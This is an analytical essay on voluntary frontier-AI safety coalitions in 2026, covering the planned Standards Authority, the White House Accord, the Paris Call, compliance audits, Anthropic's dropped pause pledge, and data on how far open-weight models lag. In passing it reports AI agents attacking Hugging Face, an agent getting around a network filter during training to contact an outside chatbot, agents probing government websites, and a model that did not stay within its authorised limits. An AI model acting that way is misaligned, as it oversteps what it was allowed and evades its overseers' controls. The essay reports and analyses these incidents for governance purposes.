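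The incident explains the timing of what followed better than it explains the content. Three Mile Island and Bhopal also came shortly before their industries founded safety clubs, but the nuclear club was strict and the chemical club was lenient. A disaster makes companies want to be seen acting together, but they still have to decide how much they will let others check.

### The planned Standards Authority

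Three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. They are modeling it on FINRA, the American brokers' regulator. The details come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information, so they are less certain than the plan itself. The companies tentatively call the planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

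Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority would decide how members test models before release, how they report incidents, and what outside auditors must do to earn a certificate. The companies' working group has already considered well-known people to run it. Nobody has said what the authority could do to a member that failed a test or hid an incident.

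That omission matters because a developer that left the Standards Authority, unlike a broker expelled from FINRA, could stay in business. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, which might have solved this problem, but the White House's plan for it stalled, so they had to choose between waiting for the government and starting without it.

The founders can write the tests while the membership is small, as Downs and his colleagues recommend, and offer them to others later. But the reported plan leaves open how others would join, and Meta and many open-source developers are expected to be outside at first. If the founders settle the tests before the terms for joining, outsiders will reasonably suspect that the tests suit the founders' products. An early promise to admit anyone who passes, with a fixed date for the first admissions, would help to reduce that suspicion.

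### The White House Accord

Five days after The Information's story, one of those expected outsiders turned out to have founded its own coalition. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, draws on reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg proposed the White House Accord and circulated the draft. The idea came from his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Jensen Huang helped gather support, and President Trump and the chief executives agreed on the text over lunch on 29 September.

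Zuckerberg started a separate coalition on terms he preferred, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed its agreement. Theories of coalition growth usually omit this option and assume that an outsider either joins or stays out. The new coalition may have made the Standards Authority harder to expand, because Meta can now tell critics that it already belongs to a safety agreement. Other powerful rivals left out of a founding coalition will probably start their own too.

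The accord asked companies for four layers of safety controls and originally had no penalties or timetable. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball says it focuses on independent audits and strong internal controls. He lists xAI as a signatory, while other accounts list its owner, SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

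On 3 December the six companies met members of the administration's AI task force and accepted some dates. CNA (2026) gives the White House's summary:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce how it plans to put its internal controls into effect.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

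The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened to Hugging Face. The incident therefore seems to have influenced the accord's content as well as its timing.

The terms became firmer within about two months, while the coalition still had six members and no newcomers to object. This is one of the few cases in this record of a coalition tightening its commitments after members had signed. The companies may have found deadlines easy to accept because deadlines don't set a standard for quality. A company could hire an auditor by 31 December and give that auditor wide access to its models or almost none.

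The Standards Authority is supposed to certify auditors, but its founders hope to launch it around the end of the year at the earliest, so the six companies will have to choose auditors before it has certified any. If the authority later develops a respected certificate, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX might hire certified auditors to avoid awkward questions, and would then follow part of its rules without joining. If it is slow, the auditors the six companies have already hired will determine how audits are done.

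Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and something "that the whole industry could come to". He began with terms that nearly everyone could accept and left it to later meetings to make them stricter, which is the opposite of sequential construction. Any two or three of the six members can resist a stricter proposal, and only the White House has much power to insist on one. So far it has insisted on a timetable, but it is unknown whether it would insist on a result.

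### The Paris Call

Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

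The Paris Call's signatories vary in how close they are to the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the leading developers. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs makes image generators, so promises about models that might escape human control will rarely affect them. Hugging Face signed four months after it was attacked. Because it distributes other people's models, it could help carry out the call's aims in ways that a developer couldn't.

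Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, so his government had a chance to sign. Google's absence is harder to explain, since it signed the White House Accord and is planning the Standards Authority. It may object to the Paris Call's requirement that companies follow safety standards set or recognised by national authorities and accept their oversight, which goes further than the accord. But Microsoft accepted that requirement after declining to sign the weaker accord, so strictness alone can't explain which agreements companies sign.

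The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) begins with a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. In the version on Government.nl, developers "commit" to disclose what their models can do and to have mechanisms for shutting them down, even during training and internal use. They only "acknowledge" the danger that people will strip the safeguards from open-weight models. They commit to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. The signatories also see value in exploring whether a new system for sharing warnings would help.

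The four developers in the earlier invented example added "where appropriate" to attract newcomers, but the Paris text included the phrase from the start. Its drafters had to satisfy six governments and ten companies at one meeting, so they made concessions before anybody signed. A historian who looked only for later amendments would miss this kind of weakening. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, and the text contains no shared limits on risk.

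Even the number of founders is uncertain. The Dutch government published a list on 10 November with nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the leaders of the same nine governments took part in the meeting. The Dutch may have listed everyone who attended, or the three added governments may have signed overnight. According to the Canadian page, the list was open to new endorsements and still being updated. ABC Color also mentions seven companies, but only as the number with executives at the meeting. Anyone comparing an early count with a later one could easily mistake a correction to the list for new members joining.

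The copies of the text also differ slightly. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version leaves it out. One wording probably comes from an earlier draft. Knowing which would be useful, because a coalition that added verification at the last minute is more promising than one that removed it.

Sixteen companies from several continents had made joint commitments in Seoul two and a half years before the Paris Call, which cites those commitments. It is therefore hard to accept the French presidency's description of the call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to an international response to frontier risks. The call is more original in that governments and developers made promises to one another in the same document. Governments agreed, for instance, to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage and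 to give whistleblowers secure channels. Such promises could become a private benefit for companies, which want to know what they might have to pay for.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't fully explain the Paris Call either. The meeting continued talks that political leaders and AI companies had held at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, several weeks before the attack. The incident may have made more companies willing to sign, but the French government already wanted an agreement.

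### Other calls and the plan for the G20

Seven weeks earlier, in September, France had stayed out of another coalition, in which the leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human control over the most advanced AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* notes France's absence. By Stan's count, 21 countries and the European Union signed. The Paris Call cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the same appeal, as part of the groundwork for cooperation. France may have preferred, as Zuckerberg did, to host an agreement rather than join someone else's, although countries also differ over the wording of such statements.

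King Charles gathered many of the same companies at Buckingham Palace on 4 December to launch the Dumfries House Principles. The Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* describes ten principles, including that humans must always control AI and that it must be safe, honest and transparent by design. The National reports that executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended, and that the principles were not meant to shape regulation.

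The principles don't belong in a count of coalitions with members, because attending a reception didn't commit a company to anything. They do show that a neutral host can bring Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together within weeks of a pledge that only one of them signed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to turn this kind of access into a global agreement, which leaders would ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. If he succeeds, the number of voluntary signatures will matter much less, because governments will have agreed on what to require.

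### Why the same companies keep signing different texts

The next table follows twelve developers through the coalitions since 2023. The first four columns give the membership at the date shown.

| Developer | White House (July 2024) | Forum (May 2024) | Seoul (early 2025) | EU code (August 2025) | Accord (2026) | Paris Call (2026) | Planning the Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
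| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | In part | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
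| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Companies sign in groups at a ceremony, and very few join later. After the White House's second ceremony in September 2023, only Apple joined in the next ten months. The Seoul commitments gained four companies after the summit, and the accord gained none in its first two months. This differs from growth by tipping, in which companies would join faster as the membership rose.

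This pattern suggests that companies join because the host invites them, and that existing members do little to attract others. The evidence isn't conclusive, because officials like to save announcements for a summit, which could make gradual persuasion look like a sudden jump. But if existing members did much to attract others, Amazon would have had good reason to join the accord after six of its competitors and partners had signed.

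Theory would predict this lack of pull, since most of these coalitions offer nothing that becomes more valuable with size. A public promise to test models does about as much for Nvidia's reputation whether six companies make it or sixty, and it may do less with sixty because signing no longer distinguishes the company. Only the forum's private warnings clearly improve as members join, but the forum also has the most demanding entry conditions. The record therefore contains no real test of a club good whose value grows with membership and which is open to any developer willing to meet the terms.

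The leading American developers have also become less united. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon belonged to all four of the earlier coalitions in the table, and Meta belonged to three. In 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Paris Call, while Amazon signed neither. Joining one coalition evidently doesn't commit a company to joining the next, even when the promises overlap.

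One explanation is that the commitments have become more demanding. A deadline for hiring an auditor, or a duty to follow standards under a government's oversight, is harder to accept than a plan that a company writes for itself. Another explanation is that several hosts now compete for signatures, so a company can choose the text it likes best and decline the rest. This would make it harder for a small group to grow, because reluctant actors can always join or start a less demanding coalition.

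In the cases above, the terms stayed the same or became slightly firmer after the first signatures, which gives little support to the fear that members will weaken a strict text to admit newcomers. But newer coalitions have not always included the strictest promise of the older ones. In Seoul, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't bring under their own limits. Under the Paris Call, companies should have a way to shut a model down, but the text doesn't specify what level of risk would require them to use it. Five of the Paris Call's ten corporate signatories (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) had made the Seoul promise, and the later text does not release them from it.

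## Audits of whether AI developers keep shared safety commitments

If nobody checks whether developers keep a safety commitment, a developer can sign it without giving anything up. In the earlier example of eight developers, suppose three founders are cautious and membership brings a club good worth 2.5 for each fellow member. A fourth developer gets 12 by staying out and 13.5 by joining and being cautious. If it joins and secretly skips the safety work, it gets 19.5, and the coalition grows without becoming more cautious. The founders can cheat too. If three of the four members cheat, the honest one gets 1.5 and the others get 11.5 each.

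The club good in this example would remain even if members cheated, as would shared security research. If the club good were a good reputation, members might lose it once the public learned they had broken the rules, and outsiders would then lose their reason to join.

Suppose the members expel anyone they catch cheating. A member that cheats gains 6, because it saves the cost of 10 but loses the 4 it would have gained from its own caution. In a group of four, an expelled member would lose a club good worth 7.5, so cheating is worthwhile unless the others have at least an 80% chance of catching it. In a group of eight, it would lose 17.5, so a chance of about 34% is enough to deter cheating. A coalition therefore needs its best audits while it is small and has the least experience running them.

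### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the 16 companies that made promises to President Biden in 2023 and 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards for finding flaws in its AI systems, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

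The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The founding companies scored higher than later joiners. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. (The individual scores printed for the second group average 42.9%, so one or two are probably misprints.) Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the founders' head start explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the founders' existing business practices better.

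Inflection was a founder but scored only 36.7%. The other six founders, which are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74.4%. They may have scored well because they were founders, because the forum publishes advice on meeting such commitments, or because large frontier developers have more staff to write safety reports. The scores can't show which of these explanations is right.

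The study measured disclosure as much as conduct. A company got a point only if it had published evidence, although just one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights from theft, but some of them may guard the weights well and have good reason not to explain how. The average score for marking AI-generated content, 92.2%, overstates what companies did, because half of them made no models that produce sound or images and passed automatically.

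Every company also got the point for reporting what its models can do, but such reporting helps sell the models anyway. The study didn't score developers that had never signed, such as xAI and Mistral. Without a comparison with outsiders, which was possible for Responsible Care, it can't show that the commitments changed what companies did.

### Who published the frameworks promised at Seoul

The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, as Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains.

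Twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, ten months after that summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The twelve that published include ten of the sixteen original signatories and two of the four that joined later, but four later joiners are too few for a useful comparison.

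The Midas Project, a watchdog group, reviewed the companies that signed the Seoul summit commitments when the deadline arrived. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reported its conclusion that they had not done all they promised. Some companies were late, including xAI, which released its final framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline. Others had little left to do. Anthropic, for example, had published its first policy in September 2023, eight months before the summit.

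A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve such frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%, so the strictness of the criteria doesn't fully explain the low scores.

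Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a research group that helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. They also scored whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well by setting a precise danger threshold too high for any model to ever reach.

### The 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). No company scored above a C+. Four companies' grades fell from the previous edition, and only Meta's rose.

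The table sets the three sets of results side by side. A dash means that the study didn't cover the developer.

| Developer | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Index grade and score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | – |
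| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43.4% | 8% | – |
| Inflection | 36.7% | None published | – |
| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Magic | – | 11% | – |
| Naver | – | 10% | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | None published | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | None published | F (0.33) |

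The White House study also covered IBM (53.3%), Salesforce (50.0%), and Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI (36.7% each).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the founders of the planned Standards Authority, take the top three places in the index. This fits the earlier suspicion that developers with the least to change join a coalition first. The authority's first tests will therefore show little about whether it can improve a weak developer.

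The index measures more than whether companies kept their commitments. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, an endorsement that none of the shared commitments required. The experts could also decide how much weight to give each indicator.

Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's previous assessment (2025) described xAI's framework as "substantially implemented". In 2026, xAI didn't return the institute's survey, and the description changed to "in progress". The description may have changed because xAI stopped following parts of its framework, or only because it stopped answering questions about it.

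The experts' most serious conclusion was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

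Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required stronger safeguards as the company's models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

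Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Its reasoning matches the eight-developer example, in which a developer that is cautious alone loses 6. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on published risk reports, outside reviews of them and a roadmap for safety work.

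Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a common reaction was to ask why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. One of the index's experts said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The critics have a point, because rivals can't rely on a promise that a company drops when it becomes hard to keep. But Anthropic announced the change openly, and it was not the first developer to make its caution depend on what its rivals did. Before February, Stelling and colleagues had already found in their assessment that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors.

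The new condition also does less to help a coalition grow than a true conditional commitment, in which a company promises to pause if its rivals do. Under the new condition, the company will pause only when it is well ahead, so a rival can bring about the pause only by falling behind, not by agreeing to pause too.

By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three wanted several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on identical and verifiable terms. None offered to go first, and they did not specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

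### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic soon stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had responded to its own models' breaches by halting external tests of their hacking abilities and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

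OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

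No rival publicly said it was slowing down in response. 9to5Mac reported that xAI released a new model, Grok 4.6, on 12 August and that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after describing its own pause. On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, though it restricted access at first. Meta came closest, as Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but ETV Bharat reported that he also implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

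Release dates are weak evidence, however, because most of a model's training happens before its release. A rival could have slowed its training in August with no visible effect for months. Within days, OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, which it could do without stopping any work.

Both companies paused after their own failures and had to repair their controls before they could safely continue, so they may not have been trying to set an example. But the pauses are some evidence against Anthropic's argument in February. On 7 September, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI joint first, so neither had lost its lead by pausing for a few weeks. The old policy could have required a much longer pause, which might have lost a company its lead.

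### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. xAI had promised to share the results of its safety tests, which normally appear in a report called a model card. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, outsiders could see that the report was missing.

Incident reports are less dependable, because a company has to notice an incident before it can report it. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July covered breaches that went back to April. METR's later investigation shows that outsiders can reconstruct an incident in detail once a company gives them access, but someone has to notice the incident first.

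Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit, according to how much confidence each one justifies:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them.
- Level 2 is a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

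Signatories of the White House Accord must hire auditors by the end of 2026, but those auditors could work at either of the first two levels or below them. Even a sound audit can go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring as well as periodic inspections.

Companies also control much of what auditors can do. They usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment that uses confidential information, and they can influence its timing, its scope and whether the results are published. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read included a commitment to let outside evaluators publish without interference. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures.

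The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could see more, including models that a company uses only internally. This would fill a gap. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after its staff were already using the model widely. But embedded evaluators would do little to reassure rivals unless they could report problems without the company's permission.

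Outsiders still can't verify how fast a company's internal research is moving. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models for those ratings. No rival has a comparable figure that an outsider has checked.

Outsiders can't rule out a training run that a company hasn't declared. They may be able to estimate how much electricity a data centre uses, but they can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An auditor would need a record of how the company uses all its computing power, including any that it rents, and a way to confirm that the record was complete. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how companies allocate computing power, but a guarantee against deception requires a level of audit that isn't yet possible.

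A founding coalition could therefore enforce a rule about testing models before release much sooner than one about the pace of research. In the eight-developer example, a coalition of four had to catch at least 80% of cheats. Four real developers that agreed to slow their research would probably catch far fewer. They would have to trust one another, but several of them have written policies that allow for their rivals being careless.

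## Data on concentration, outside rivals and disagreement in frontier AI

If a founding group slowed its research, outsiders would start to catch up, even if the group's members fully trusted one another. How soon outsiders would close the gap depends on how many developers are near the frontier, how much computing power the outsiders can get and how far behind they are.

### Who holds the frontier

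Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table lists a leading model from each of seven developers in Epoch's May 2026 data. Several of these developers have since released stronger models.

| Developer | Country | Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
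| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max | 20 April | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |

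The ranges are too wide to rank the top four. The evidence that American companies lead as a group is stronger, since Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 through 2025 came from the United States.

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explains why so few companies lead. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs very little, so the company with the most customers can have the lowest training cost per customer. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the best models to tend towards a natural monopoly, with intense competition among less capable models.

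Concentration makes a founding group easier to run. Three companies form only three pairs that have to check on each other, while ten companies form 45. Vipra and Korinek add that producers with fewer competitors may give more weight to the harm their models could do, because they are under less pressure to release them quickly. Weak competition can also help a company capture its regulator.

### Who has the computing power

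The three founders of the planned Standards Authority have a smaller lead in computing power than in models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the total, and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used slightly less than half of that. On these figures, the three founders together used between a quarter and a third of the world's total. With Meta and xAI, the share was probably still below half.

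Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. Much of the remaining computing power runs things like advertising systems, so an outsider couldn't simply take it over. But there is enough of it that the founders can't count on a shortage of computing power to hold their rivals back.

The founders' share of the world's computing power may grow even if no new members join. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power each year up to 2025, while the world's supply tripled in 2025. If the two leading companies started with 20% of the supply and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's supply kept tripling, their share would double in about two and a half years.

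Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of another. Chip sales are also concentrated. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia earns about half of its data-centre revenue from four or five customers.

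These suppliers could enforce a safety rule that the founders can't. If the five large owners all refused to serve a developer that had hidden a serious incident, the developer would struggle to train its next model, though it could still look for chips among the owners of the other 29%. But each supplier would profit by taking on a customer the others had turned away, so the suppliers have a free-rider problem of their own. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are also not among the planners of the Standards Authority.

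### How far behind the outsiders are

Researchers usually measure an outside developer's lag by finding the earliest leading model that its model matches and counting the months between the two releases. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking ability in its 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

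AISI also built a simulated company network. Breaking into it requires 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. CAISI found that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results put the gap at two months. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests that nobody outside could have trained on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives more recent figures for hacking.

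| Measured by | Outside models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | Chinese | General | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

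Estimates of the lag can differ even within one organisation's data. Epoch AI's figure of four months corresponds to a gap of 8 points on its index. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a rise of 8 points would take about seven months.

Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the choice of tests. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate it, because testers often use outside hosting companies that may run the open models badly.

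A small difference in scores can also hide a long lag. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) describes a Stanford report that put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a science test and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but neither model had much room left to improve. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

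Outsiders are further behind on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and CAISI that used 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 never did. But a model months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on AISI's simulated network in one of ten attempts. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

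### How long the founders could slow down

Suppose all the leading developers of closed models join the founding group and slow down, while open-weight developers continue at the frontier's previous speed. If the outsiders start L months behind and the founders slow to a fraction s of their old speed, the outsiders catch up after L / (1 − s) months. The table uses AISI's range of four to seven months for L.

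| Founders' new speed | Outsiders draw level if the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half speed | 8 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 16 months | 28 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer than a full stop but doesn't add any more time for safety work. If the founders worked at half speed for eight months, they would make four months' progress and end up four months behind their original schedule, the same delay as a full stop of four months. At any speed, they can delay the frontier by at most the length of the outsiders' lag before the outsiders catch up.

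This calculation assumes that outsiders' progress doesn't depend on the leaders, which may be wrong. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, in this case training Kimi K3 on an Anthropic model's answers. The accusation is unproven. According to The Decoder, distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other tasks, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and Moonshot would have had few such answers to learn from. If the founders stopped releasing better models and outsiders slowed to three-quarters of their old speed as a result, a full stop could last 5.3 to 9.3 months.

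The founders' real lead may also be longer than the one measured from release dates, because they use some models internally before releasing them. But outsiders have recently been gaining on the leaders in hacking, which would shorten every period in the table. AISI warns that its results for hacking don't apply to other abilities, such as helping with biological weapons.

The most important assumption is that every leading developer joins. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's Muse Spark was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both released two months earlier. If the other three developers stopped completely and Meta kept going, Meta would catch up in about two months. This estimate is very uncertain, and at the bottom of Muse Spark's range, it would have been nearly five months behind. The closest outsider limits how long the founders can pause before someone catches up,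 so founders who want to slow down would gain more time by recruiting Meta than by recruiting twenty small developers.

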